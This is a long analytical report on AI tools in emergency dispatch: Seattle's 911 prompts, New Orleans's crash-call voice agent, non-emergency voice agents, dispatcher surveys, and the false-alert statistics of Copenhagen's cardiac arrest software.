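Critics also ask why the city never reviewed the software under its surveillance ordinance. According to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026), the law is meant to give the council and the public more information when the city acquires surveillance technology. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told Beekman he did not see how the department could avoid a review. He accepts that the city has long recorded 911 calls and that the calls are partly public, but thinks AI analysis adds a new complication.

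The city's treatment of similar software makes the legal answer less obvious. The Fire Department's main dispatch program recommends which vehicles to send, based on the caller's location and reported problem. It counted as surveillance technology when Garcia and Jones (2022) examined it for the city auditor in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*. *2023 Annual Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Stepper, Alderson and Jones, 2024) reports that the city's technology department decided in September 2024 that the program no longer met the definition. The Fire Department could argue that Corti's software also just recommends a response. But Corti analyses the caller's speech directly, while the dispatch program works from information that staff enter.

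A surveillance review would have given the council a chance to ask about outcomes and bias before the department started using the prompts, though it probably would not have revealed whether they were safe for patients, which is a medical question. The technology officer's 2019 memo had already given the department its own reason to ask about bias. The linguist Emily Bender also notes in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter she co-writes, that speech processing works less well for some people than for others.

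The department has since been more open about another Corti product, an app that transcribes ambulance crews' conversations with patients. Crews are testing the app, and the city has published Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), which describes the safeguards. Crews are supposed to tell patients about the app before using it and turn it off if a patient objects. They then check the transcript against their own notes. The assessment does not cover the 911 prompts.

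Offering the same choice on an emergency call would be harder, because an explanation could delay help and a distressed caller might not understand it. But the city could put a notice on its website and publish regular figures on the prompts without delaying anyone. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues that callers wrongly sent out of the 911 system have a right to know how it happened. To respect that right, the department would have to record whether a prompt appeared on each call and what the dispatcher did.

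The council's response in September focused more on the nurse line than on the AI. Councilmember Rob Saka approved of keeping dispatchers in control, and Kettle said his main task was tracking the ambulances. The mayor's office had said in June that it was developing a way to reassess AI uses the city had previously authorised. After the 2019 memo became public in November, several experts called for the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation.

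The case for suspending the prompts is that the department has not shown that they help anyone, and people with a medical emergency cannot take their call elsewhere. But nobody has shown that the prompts have harmed anyone either, and turning them off might send more ambulances to minor cases. As a compromise, the city could suppress a random share of the prompts and follow every transferred patient. This would produce better evidence than switching the software off for everyone, which would only provide another before-and-after count. But it would leave some callers exposed to an unevaluated system for longer, so the city would need to tell residents about the trial and set a date for publishing the results.

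## AI voice agents that answer calls in New Orleans and elsewhere

In New Orleans, a voice agent speaks to some 911 callers before any person does, whereas Seattle's software only makes suggestions to a dispatcher. Many of the callers who get the agent hang up before they speak to a person. The city uses the agent only for additional calls about car crashes that dispatchers already know about. Most voice agents elsewhere answer non-emergency lines, where their main safety task is to recognize callers who do have an emergency.

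### The New Orleans rule

The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which answers New Orleans's 911 calls, has used an AI voice agent since autumn 2023. The agent is made by Carbyne, an emergency call centre software company. In GovTech's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* (2026), a reprint of a local newspaper report, Carbyne's co-founder says that rush-hour crashes were each prompting hundreds of calls. Dispatchers answered calls in order, so someone calling about a heart attack had to wait behind people reporting the same crash. OPCD's director, Karl Fasold, gave a lower figure of 20 or more calls per crash in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*.

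The agency set out the full rule in OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026):

1. Someone has already reported a crash, and responders know about it.
2. All operators are busy.
3. A new 911 call comes in from within 200 metres of the crash.
4. The agent answers as New Orleans 911, names the location of the crash and asks whether the caller is phoning about it.
5. Any answer except "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person.
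6. If the answer is "yes", the agent says that 911 knows about the accident. It tells callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and says that others may hang up.

The agent gets the locations of crashes from the dispatch system, which Carbyne connected it to. OPCD still logs and records each call, so detectives can find witnesses later.

The invented examples below show how the rule works for different callers near a known crash.

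| Caller | Likely answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Passer-by who saw the crash | "Yes" | Hangs up, leaving operators free for other calls |
| Resident with chest pain | "No" | Returns to the queue after a short delay |
| Injured driver | "Yes" | Reaches a person only by staying on the line |
| Witness to a second crash at the same corner | "Yes" | May hang up, so nobody hears about the second crash |

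The rule handles unclear answers well because it sends silent or confused callers to a person. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) quotes a commenter who wondered what would happen to a caller who has to be discreet and pretends to order a pizza. Under the published rule, that caller would go back to the human queue, since asking for a pizza is not a "yes".

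A "yes" is riskier because callers then have to judge whether their information is new, and the agent has not told them what dispatchers already know. The twentieth caller might be the first to see that a passenger is trapped, but might reasonably assume that someone else has already told 911. If that caller said only "yes" and hung up, the recording would contain nothing useful.

Press accounts differ from the agency's on the second condition. GovTech reports that the system immediately routes anyone calling from within 200 metres to the agent, and doesn't mention whether operators are busy. OPCD's version probably describes current practice better, since Fasold has repeated it in several places. But he was also a main source for the GovTech article, and the rule may have changed. OPCD's original announcement (2023) said the system would start when it detected a spike in calls.

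If all operators are busy, the resident with chest pain would have to wait anyway, and the agent's question adds almost no delay as long as callers keep their place in the queue. OPCD has not said whether they do. If an operator is free, the question delays someone who could have reached a person at once.

### How much time the agent saves

Fasold told GovTech that the agent saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day. He estimated that the agency was about 40% short of full staffing. Part of the saving comes from making fewer callbacks. Staff normally have to call back people who hang up while waiting, but Fasold told Audacy that a caller who has spoken to the agent no longer counts as an abandoned call.

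The vendor's figures are harder to interpret. Carbyne's *How New Orleans 911 Achieved a 30% Reduction in Redundant Calls* reports more than 3,500 "events" triaged in 90 days, or about 40 a day. It also estimates that the agent can handle six of every 20 calls about a crash, saving staff up to 16 minutes, or 2 minutes 40 seconds for each call it handles.

Carbyne does not define an "event" clearly enough to tell how much time the agent saves. If each event is a call that ended with the agent, 40 a day would save about 1 hour 50 minutes, close to Fasold's estimate. But if the agent answered 40 calls a day and only 30% ended with it, the saving would be about half an hour.

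Carbyne also claims that distressed callers got an answer "up to 40 seconds quicker on average", but it does not give the waiting times before and after. Those callers may not have reached a person sooner. If the wait is measured only until the AI agent picks up, the average falls even for callers who then go back to the queue.

To show that the tool speeds up help, OPCD would need to publish how long callers with other emergencies waited for a person, with and without the tool. It would also need to report how often callers who said "yes" had new information. OPCD says its compliance team has "heavily audited" the tool, but it has not released the results.

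### The Bourbon Street attack

On 1 January 2025, an attacker drove a truck into crowds on Bourbon Street. Fasold told GovTech that an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls and routed them to a person, and that the incident was treated as a hit-and-run crash for about 20 seconds.

This is hard to reconcile with the published rule, which requires an earlier report of a crash nearby. An unrelated crash may have been on record, a police officer may have reported the truck by radio before anyone phoned, or the rule may have been different at the time. The public accounts are not detailed enough to settle this, and they omit what the two callers told the agent.

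It is also unclear whether the software had anything to do with the hit-and-run label. People made a similar assumption that morning. The city's ambulance chief, Bill Salmeron, told Axon (2025), a police technology company, that a supervisor had phoned him about a truck that had hit a few people. It sounded fairly routine to him until he turned on the radio and heard the number of casualties.

The location rule could not have corrected that description, because neither a caller's position nor a dispatch record of a crash there shows whether the driver meant to hit people, how many are hurt, or whether the attack is still going on. The agent's question would not have helped much either, because a witness who had watched the truck hit a crowd could truthfully answer "yes" when asked about an accident at that corner.

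Both calls reached a person, and there is no public evidence that the 20 seconds changed the response. But if the incident had stayed on record as a crash for longer while all operators were busy, the agent could have told many more witnesses that 911 already knew about it. The tool depends on someone correcting the record quickly, but it also means dispatchers hear from fewer witnesses. One safeguard would be to switch the agent off for any crash that involves pedestrians or draws far more calls than usual.

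Fasold has said that the agent will never handle real emergency calls. That is a reasonable aim, but the agent has to answer a call before anyone knows what it is about, and it has answered two calls about the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street.

### The false story of August 2026

In August 2026, a Shreveport Times article, Tyler's *New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human* (2026), led many people to believe that the city was replacing its dispatchers with AI. The article contradicted its headline by reporting that the agent would only direct emergency calls to a human dispatcher. It left out the 200-metre limit and the condition that all operators be busy.

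Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* reports that the New York Post, Fox and Newsweek ran similar stories, and that worried residents called city council members and the mayor's office. Fasold objected in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that the reporter had never contacted the agency.

On 10 August the newspaper changed the headline to *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* and added the agency's rule. The note at the top said only that the story had been "updated to include more information". The same day, CBN News' *Major US City Becomes First in Country to Hand 911 Calls Over* (2026) was still repeating the original version.

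OPCD might have found it easier to correct the story if residents had already known about the agent. The agency announced the tool publicly in 2023. But according to GovTech, callers are not explicitly told that they are speaking to an AI system, although the voice is obviously not human.

OPCD also runs 311, the city's non-emergency line, and plans to use an AI agent there for questions about city services. Fasold told Axios that a mistake on 311 is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience", whereas on 911 someone could die. Many other agencies have made the same distinction.

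### How non-emergency agents spot an emergency

Most agencies with voice agents use them only on the non-emergency line, for matters such as noise complaints and towed cars. The risk is that some people call this line about an emergency, often because they don't realise how serious it is.

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, introduced an agent called Ava in November 2024. Calls to its non-emergency line had risen by 91% in five years, according to a notice from the county's dispatch agency, SNO911. SNO911 gave the developer, a Seattle company called Aurelian, 1,000 recent calls to help build the system, according to the agency's staff briefing, *Aurelian Primer* (2024). If Ava identifies an emergency, it transfers the caller to the 911 lines. Otherwise it collects the details and sends dispatchers a digital card with a transcript.

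Neighbouring Kitsap County uses the same agent, and KIRO 7 (2026) describes a demonstration call there. When the caller says she thinks she is following a drunk driver, Ava flags a potential emergency and asks her to stay on the line for a dispatcher, or to hang up and dial 911. Redialling may help if the transfer is slow, but the caller must then start again with a new call, perhaps at the back of a queue.

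Ava checks for signs of an emergency throughout the call, according to Bainbridge Island Review's *Kitsap 911 adds AI non-emergency line*. This matters because callers may mention the most worrying detail only in passing. FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* describes a Snohomish call from a woman whose husband was stuck in a chair lift between floors. After she mentioned that he had a health condition, Ava transferred her to an emergency dispatcher.

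Agencies also differ in which calls they pass to a person. The City of Phoenix says it sends callers to a 911 operator if they need a police officer to respond. The rule is broader in Benton County, Washington, where the agent transfers any urgent or complex call, according to Benton County Emergency Services' *Aurelian Call Assistant*. In Salt Lake County, where an agent was due to start on 4 December 2026, the dispatch centre's director told KSL that it was "set very sensitive" to emergencies (*AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*). That setting should reduce missed emergencies but increase unnecessary transfers.

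The rule for calls the agent can't handle may matter just as much. In Snohomish County, the agent tells these callers that someone will follow up, according to SNO911's briefing. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* notes that callers can ask for a person, but they have to know that they need one. In Ontario, the agent on Peel Regional Police's non-emergency line immediately transfers anyone it cannot help or does not understand, according to the force's *Peel Police Introduce AI Tool to Improve Non-Emergency Call Handling*. Peel's approach is safer for a caller whose emergency the agent has failed to understand.

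A transfer also works better if the caller does not have to repeat everything. Aurelian says that when Ava detects an emergency, the caller's details, location and key statements appear in the dispatcher's checklist. This works through a second product, which Snohomish County also uses. It should save time, but the dispatcher still needs to confirm the address because any mistake in it would carry over.

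### Many call counts, few outcomes

Agencies and vendors mostly report how many calls the agents keep away from dispatchers. SNO911 puts the reduction at up to 70% or more. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) cites reductions of up to 40% at Jeffcom, a Colorado centre, and 36% on average in Monterey County, California. In Indiana, Lake County's agent handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). These figures suggest that the agents reduce dispatchers' work but, like Seattle's count of transfers, they don't show whether the agents' decisions were safe.

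Even the savings can be hard to attribute to AI. In Arlington County, Virginia, callers state their reason for calling, and Amazon software matches it to a list and asks them to confirm. If they do, it offers to text them a link. *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs*, a paper by Kane, the operations manager of the county's call centre, reports 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the same period of 2022.

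But the county had also hired a contractor to take notifications of towed vehicles. The centre handled 19,318 of these in 2022, or nearly 9,700 every six months. If the contractor took over all of them, that would account for about 44% of the reduction.

Snohomish County's figures come closer to measuring safety. Ava went live on the day of a severe storm, and the non-emergency line received about 2,500 calls in 48 hours. FOX 13 Seattle reports that Ava flagged 149 of them (6%) as potential emergencies and transferred them. The report doesn't say how many of those 149 calls, or of the other 2,350 or so, were real emergencies, so Ava's positive predictive value and sensitivity can't be calculated. If 1% of the unflagged callers had an emergency, Ava missed about 24, and its sensitivity was at most 86%.

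Some agencies test their agents before launch. Fairfax County (2025), in Virginia, ran a limited test on calls that needed no police, fire or medical response. This was cautious, but such calls reveal little about how well an agent recognises emergencies. In Washington State, 92.9 ZZU reports that Spokane's dispatch agency tried its agent for two hours on a line that gets more than 250,000 calls a year. At the average rate, that is about 60 calls. If the agent mishandled an emergency in one call out of 200, a 60-call test would have about a three in four chance of finding no such errors.

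In Massachusetts, the Westcomm dispatch centre planned a phased rollout, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). Introducing an agent gradually limits the harm from early mistakes, but only if staff look for them. Dispatchers could listen to a random sample of the calls that ended with the agent and check whether those callers phoned 911 soon afterwards. The sample would need to be large, because even if 300 calls included no missed emergencies, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, there would be about 2,000 missed emergencies among the more than 200,000 calls Ava has handled in Snohomish County.

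None of these agencies appears to have published such an audit, a count of failed transfers, or data on what happened to callers afterwards.

### Outside the United States

Britain is introducing AI on the police non-emergency number, 101, which receives 20 million calls a year. About a fifth are for other organisations, such as local councils. The government's announcement, *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time* (2026), describes software that matches the reason for a call to a list and redirects callers who do not need the police.

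The software tells callers how it has interpreted their problem, and they must accept or reject this before it redirects them. If the category is broad, it asks extra safety questions, and if there is any doubt, it passes the call to the police. Callers can always ask for a person. Asking for confirmation should catch many speech recognition errors, but it won't help callers who have misjudged the problem themselves.

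The government says the safeguards ensure nobody who needs the police is diverted by accident. It reports successful pilots in 15 police forces but gives no error rate. If the software wrongly diverted one in 1,000 of the 16 million calls a year that are for the police, that would be 16,000 calls.

Seoul uses its system for a much riskier task, answering emergency calls. Since March 2025, an AI "callbot" has taken calls to 119, South Korea's fire and ambulance number, when too many come in at once. It asks what has happened and where, then puts urgent callers through to staff first. Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting* reports that the callbot can handle 240 calls at the same time. In its first four months, it took 11,434 reports and classified 2,250, about one in five, as urgent.

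During a surge, callers would otherwise hear a recorded message asking them to wait, so even an imperfect agent could help by finding the most urgent cases. But a caller it wrongly classified as non-urgent could wait behind others who needed help less. The published figures do not show how many of the remaining 9,184 reports were urgent.

Seoul's callbot also handles repeat calls differently from the agent in New Orleans. When several similar reports come from one area, it analyses them together for signs of a larger disaster, such as a fire or a building collapse, according to the Seoul Metropolitan Government (2025). Such a feature might have flagged a burst of calls from Bourbon Street as a warning, but it would also have to avoid raising the alarm over every crash that draws 20 callers.

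The city planned to extend the callbot to some emergency calls outside surges, with a pilot in the second half of 2026. Staff would at first monitor its responses in real time so they could notice mistakes during the call. The callbot would save staff time only if one person could safely monitor more than one call at once, and the city has not published how many calls a person can safely monitor.

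## What dispatchers say about AI advice and how they weigh it

In surveys, staff at US emergency call centres broadly welcome AI, particularly for routine work such as the non-emergency calls that voice agents already answer. There is much less evidence about what dispatchers think of AI advice during a live emergency. Nobody appears to have asked Copenhagen's dispatchers why the cardiac arrest alerts made so little difference to them, so the debate over whether explaining the alerts would have helped is mostly experts' hypotheses.

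### Surveys of US call centre staff

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a questionnaire answered by 740 emergency communications professionals. Respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks, such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. They broadly agreed that it would never replace human workers.

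APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications staff, seems to have run the survey with RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to 911 centres. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) names both organisations and lists the same three priority tasks, but its headline figure is two-thirds. If the two articles describe the same survey, about a quarter of the centres are presumably interested in AI but have not begun to evaluate it. Even the 42% includes both centres that use AI every day and centres that are only comparing products.

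The share of the 740 respondents who work at a centre with AI may also differ from the share of centres that have it. If nine small centres without AI send one reply each and one large centre with AI sends six, 40% of the respondents work at a centre with AI, but only 10% of the centres have it. To estimate the share of centres, the survey team would have to count each centre once and allow for those that did not reply. People interested in AI may also be more likely to answer questions about it.

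Both organisers of the survey have a stake in the subject. RapidSOS has products to sell, and APCO is writing a standard for AI in emergency call centres and studying its use with iCERT, an industry group, according to APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*. These interests may have influenced which questions they asked, though they don't make the answers wrong.

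NENA, another professional association, ran an earlier, similarly sponsored survey with Carbyne, the maker of New Orleans's voice agent. NENA's announcement of the results, *ICYMI* (2025), reports "increased openness to AI" and says that burnout had replaced staff shortages as the top concern. The survey drew 1,379 responses, according to a repost by Stirm Group. The trade site EMS1 reports that more than three-quarters of respondents said technology could make staffing gaps easier to manage, especially by screening non-emergency calls. But only 4% of centres used automated screening, and in 79% the same staff handled emergency and non-emergency calls.

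Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports, probably from the same survey, that 86% were at least somewhat comfortable with AI in call-taking and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. The 4% in 2025 covers one kind of tool in operation, while the 42% in 2026 covers any AI that a centre is at least evaluating, so the two figures do not show a tenfold rise in use.

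Most of this enthusiasm is for software that would take over some of dispatchers' work. None of the three priority tasks in the 2026 survey involves advice about how ill a patient is. A dispatcher could be glad to hand over noise complaints and still resent a warning that contradicts her judgement during a cardiac arrest call.

### What interviews cover

Interviews could show how dispatchers weigh AI advice on particular calls, but few researchers have used them for this. For its study of AI in 911 centres, NTIA made four site visits and held 14 interviews with leaders, who can describe staffing and costs but may never have had to decide whether to believe an alert.

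The interviews in *Medical dispatchers’ perception of visual information in real out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* come closer, although they are about CCTV footage, not AI. Researchers in Copenhagen had footage of cardiac arrests that 21 dispatchers had handled by phone. They invited ten to take part, choosing dispatchers who still worked there and were available, and whose footage showed the most of the patient and the resuscitation attempt.

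The same approach would work for alerts. Researchers could play a dispatcher one of her own calls, point out when the alert appeared and ask what she thought of it. They would need to do this soon after the call, before she forgot her reasoning or came up with a tidier explanation. They should also include calls with false alerts, since a dispatcher who ignored a false alert made the right choice.

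Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, writes that no empirical study has investigated why Copenhagen's dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. Hildt thinks poor communication, too little training and lack of trust are plausible reasons, and that the many false alerts may also have contributed.

### How Copenhagen introduced the alert

*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed account of the alert's introduction. About 30 specialists in medicine, computer science, law, ethics and social science examined the tool against the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI. They call the exercise a self-assessment because they worked with the researchers who had commissioned the tool, two of whom are co-authors. They excluded the vendor to avoid a conflict of interest,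 so they could not inspect the model.

The lead researcher presented the software at four staff meetings, each with an hour of training. For the next month, he was at the centre to answer questions, and every alert appeared on screen so that most dispatchers would see one before the trial began. Zicari and colleagues put the number of dispatchers at about 65. If the software flagged calls as often as in the trial, each dispatcher would have had only five or six alerts to practise with that month, and about one would have been correct.

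Accounts differ on what dispatchers were supposed to do after an alert. According to the trial's registry entry, a dispatcher who accepted an alert had to send an ambulance and a physician immediately. Zicari and colleagues write that dispatchers who saw the alert were told to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. These accounts could both be true if dispatchers had to repeat the questions before deciding whether to accept. In that case, checking an alert took only a few seconds, and reluctance to send vehicles to false alarms explains less of the dispatchers' behaviour than the registry entry suggests.

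Dispatchers also helped design the alert in several workshops, an approach that *To explain or not to explain?* recommends for building trust. Zicari and colleagues wonder whether it backfired, because dispatchers may have preferred a design that put little pressure on them to follow the alert. They suggest that a sound might have conveyed more urgency. It might also have drowned out the caller, but there is no evidence either way.

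They also hypothesize that dispatchers distrusted the software, paid it too little attention, or saw it as a way to expose their failures. A simpler possibility is that many dispatchers already suspected an arrest. Researchers could test each of these explanations.

| Possible reason | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| The dispatcher overlooked the alert | Add a sound to a random half of alerts |
| Earlier false alerts had reduced trust | Compare each dispatcher's first alerts with later ones |
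| The alert felt like criticism | Interview dispatchers in confidence |
| The dispatcher already suspected an arrest | Check whether the breathing question came before the alert |

The Copenhagen team did not compare individual dispatchers, partly to avoid jeopardising their cooperation. Each dispatcher also handles only around 15 of the about 1,000 cardiac arrests a year, too few for a reliable ranking. But the team could have studied differences across the whole group without naming anyone, such as whether experienced dispatchers responded differently from new ones.

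### Whether an explanation would help

Copenhagen's software alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without showing the reasons or a confidence level. *To explain or not to explain?* builds on the assessment by Zicari and colleagues and compares the tool as it was with an imagined version that gives reasons. The researchers based the comparison on four online workshops with between 8 and 29 participants. They did not build the second version or test it with dispatchers.

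The researchers argue that without an explanation, a dispatcher can only obey the alert or ignore it, with no information to justify either choice, so the software drives the decision rather than supporting it. They even suggest that dispatchers would probably get the best results by following the system in most cases and watching only for glaring errors.

As a remedy, the software could highlight the words that contributed most to an alert. In an example from Zicari and colleagues, the estimated probability of cardiac arrest rises when the caller says the patient is unconscious, and rises again at a mention of blue lips, which sets off the alert. A dispatcher who had missed the remark about the lips would see it on the screen. Highlighting would also expose some errors at once, such as a word the speech recogniser had transcribed wrongly.

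However, a dispatcher can check whether an alert is right without knowing why the software raised it. She can ask about breathing again, as the protocol told her to. She can also hear background sounds that the software is designed to disregard. An earlier version listened for agonal breathing, but the designers removed background noise from the model's analysis because passing buses and scraping chairs set off false alerts. If the dispatcher can hear the patient gasping, that is better evidence than any list of highlighted words.

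An explanation is therefore most useful when the check is inconclusive or when acting on the alert takes a lot of time or resources. If the caller answers "I think he's breathing", a dispatcher who can see which words triggered the alert might ask a third time or start CPR instructions anyway. An explanation adds much less when the dispatcher is only deciding whether to ask a quick question.

Explanations can also mislead. Someone having a seizure may be unconscious with blue lips while the heart is still beating. If the software raised a false alert for cardiac arrest, the highlighted words would accurately show why, but they would also make the alert more convincing. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a model's predictions. People were also worse at spotting a transparent model's errors, possibly because they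 had too much information to process. The experiments did not involve dispatchers, but dispatchers have less time than most people to process extra information.

The explanation may also not match the model. One common method, LIME, removes words from the transcript, measures how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula only approximates the model and can be wrong for a particular call. An accurate explanation may still be useless. The most influential word in Wenstrup and colleagues' stroke model was "ambulance", and a call-taker who had just offered to send one would learn nothing new from that.

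In the Swedish trial, the software used colour to show how confident it was in each recommendation, but dispatchers followed the confident and the less confident recommendations about equally often. This is only limited evidence about how dispatchers would respond to explanations, because a colour doesn't give the reason for a recommendation. Still, it is a warning against assuming that dispatchers will use extra information just because it is on the screen.

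Explanations could also have improved recognition only slightly. In the trial by Blomberg and colleagues, dispatchers who saw the alert missed only 22 arrests, so even perfect explanations could have helped them recognize at most 22 more, although they might have sped up recognition of others. *To explain or not to explain?* states that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on the alerts, which is a stronger claim than the trial's published results support.

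Several publications name the lack of explanations as a likely cause of the trial's result, but they are not independent. Hildt was one of Zicari's co-authors, and many of the people who wrote *To explain or not to explain?* also took part in the original assessment. Their agreement is better understood as one group's hypothesis than as separate findings.

### Could a dispatcher use an explanation in seconds?

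In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after the alert appeared. To speed up a typical call, an explanation would have to take effect within that time.

People read silently at about four words a second, so three highlighted words would take less than a second and a 20-word sentence about five seconds. The dispatcher also has to notice the alert, ask the caller a question and wait for the answer, which might take another 10 seconds. On this rough estimate, a few words would fit comfortably in the time available and one sentence would just about fit, but a paragraph or a chart would not.

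A dispatcher would need more time to understand the explanation than to read it. She would be reading while listening to the caller, and might miss a remark that mattered more than the explanation. She would also have to remember the context of each highlighted phrase. "Not breathing" could come from a caller saying "he's not breathing", or from the dispatcher's own question, "is he not breathing?", to which the caller answered "no".

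*To explain or not to explain?* acknowledges that dispatchers would have to evaluate explanations "very quickly", and recommends simple visual cues, training and involving dispatchers in the design. It does not test whether they can evaluate explanations that fast. A simulation could test this by giving dispatchers the same recorded calls with either a plain alert or highlighted words, then timing their next question and counting how often they acted on false alerts. It should also check what they remembered of the caller's words.

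After the call, when there is no time limit, a supervisor and a dispatcher could review old alerts, look at the words that led to each one and learn which kinds tend to be false. Explanations may be more useful for this than during calls in a centre where each dispatcher rarely sees a correct alert.

### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept wrong advice from software, even when other information contradicts it. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore advice after many false alerts. Neither of the randomised trials in dispatch measured these tendencies directly.

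Zicari and colleagues fear that dispatchers could lose skills by leaving decisions to the software, because accepting an alert may be easier than justifying its rejection, and they question whether a dispatcher would realistically ignore the system. The trial gives little support to that fear, since the alerts barely changed how quickly dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest. Measuring automation bias directly would require comparing how dispatchers handled calls when false alerts were shown and when they were suppressed.

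The same bias could also take a subtler form. A dispatcher who correctly suspects a cardiac arrest might lose confidence if no alert appears, even though the software never displays "no cardiac arrest".

The Swedish figures put a rough upper limit on automation bias in that trial. Showing dispatchers the software's ranking changed about 27 in every 100 choices, for a net gain of about six correct ones. If the advice only ever moved choices towards the software's first pick, at most about ten of those 27 changes were for the worse, and the limit is lower if some changes made no difference. "Worse" here means only that the ambulance went to a patient with a lower score for vital signs. The true figure could be anywhere from zero to ten, so the trial doesn't show whether automation bias was rare or fairly common.

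Alert fatigue is hard to distinguish from reasonable caution. In the Copenhagen trial, according to Zicari and colleagues, about half of the dispatchers' own suspicions of cardiac arrest were correct, compared with a fifth of the software's. A dispatcher who trusted her own judgment over the alert was therefore relying on the more accurate of the two. If she were fatigued, her response to equally convincing alerts would weaken as false ones accumulated.

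Dispatchers also had no dependable way to learn which alerts had been right because, as Zicari and colleagues note, ambulance crews gave them no structured feedback. A dispatcher who ignored an alert and sent an ordinary ambulance might never hear that the patient had been in cardiac arrest, but would often find out after following a false alert, because a patient whose heart is beating may push the caller away when compressions start. Dispatchers could therefore come to think the software even less reliable than it was. Regular feedback on both kinds of error would cost little and would not require changing the model.

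### Stated attitudes and recorded behaviour

Dispatchers' behaviour does not always match the attitudes reported in surveys. Most US respondents said they were comfortable with AI in call-taking, but Seattle's prompts did not make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently. Copenhagen's dispatchers helped design the alert and knew how well the software had done on recordings, but seeing the alert made no clear difference to what they did. In Sweden, some dispatchers apparently repeated the comparison in the hope of seeing the ranking, which suggests they valued it, but dispatchers overrode the ranking about a fifth of the time.

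These are different people using different tools, so the contrast does not prove that anyone's actions contradict their stated views. A person can also be comfortable with software in general and sensibly reject most of its alerts, a pattern that broad questions about comfort or openness would miss.

A better survey would describe a specific call. It might ask what dispatchers would do if an alert appeared, the caller insisted that the patient was breathing, and only one such alert in five was correct. The options could be to ask again, start CPR instructions or carry on as before. The centre could then compare the answers with its records of what the same dispatchers did on similar calls. Lee and colleagues call for evaluations under real conditions before emergency services adopt AI routinely, and this survey could run alongside one at little extra cost.

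## Missed emergencies, false alarms and unequal errors

More than four in five of the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen were false, but acting on them might still have been worthwhile, depending on how much worse it is to miss an arrest than to send unneeded help. By the same reasoning, software that advises sending less help should meet a much stricter standard. Errors may also affect some groups of callers more than others, but few researchers have checked this on real calls.

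### Why most alerts are false

During the Copenhagen trial, the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110, or one in 152, concerned a cardiac arrest. Blomberg and colleagues report a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%. These figures are enough to work out how often an alert was right:

- True alerts: 85.0% of 1,110 arrests = 944
- Calls without an arrest: 169,049 − 1,110 = 167,939
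- False alerts: 2.6% of 167,939 = 4,366
- Positive predictive value: 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366) = 17.8%

This matches the value in the paper. The paper also gives a total of 5,847 flagged calls, about 540 more than this calculation gives, with no explanation for the difference. With that total, about 16% of alerts would have been correct.

The general formula uses the prevalence, which is the share of all calls that concern the emergency:

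Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An alert was strong evidence of a cardiac arrest, because arrest calls were about 33 times as likely to trigger one as other calls (85.0% against 2.6%). But other calls outnumbered arrests by 151 to one, so there were still between four and five false alerts for every true one.

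Making the software more sensitive would barely have raised its positive predictive value, which would have reached only 20% even if the software had flagged every arrest. Raising its specificity from 97.4% to 99.4% would have made about half of its alerts correct. The dispatchers missed more arrests than the software did, but 55.8% of their suspicions were correct because their specificity was 99.6%.

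People also raise many false alarms when they listen for something rare. In north-east England, ambulance call handlers coded 1,047 calls as suspected strokes, and 134 of those patients (12.8%) had one, according to *Ambulance service call handler and clinician identification of stroke*. This coding identified 51.5% of the strokes. Counting every call in which a handler had noted a possible stroke raised that share to 76.8%, which identified 65 more strokes but added 798 false alarms.

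### When a doubtful alert is worth acting on

Let *p* be the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest, *F* the harm done by a false alarm (acting when there is no arrest), and *M* the harm done by a miss (failing to act when there is one).

Acting does harm only if there is no arrest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Not acting does harm only if there is an arrest, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when

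*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

For example, if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the dispatcher should act whenever the probability of an emergency is above 10%.

For Copenhagen, this rule should be applied only to the calls in which following the alert would have changed the response. Blomberg and colleagues estimated that following every alert would have led to 54 more recognised arrests and 1,519 more full responses to false alarms. That is about 28 unneeded responses for each additional arrest, and a probability of 54 ÷ (54 + 1,519), or 3.4%. The overall share of alerts that were right, 18%, is the wrong figure to use here because it also counts many calls in which the dispatcher sent a full cardiac arrest response anyway.

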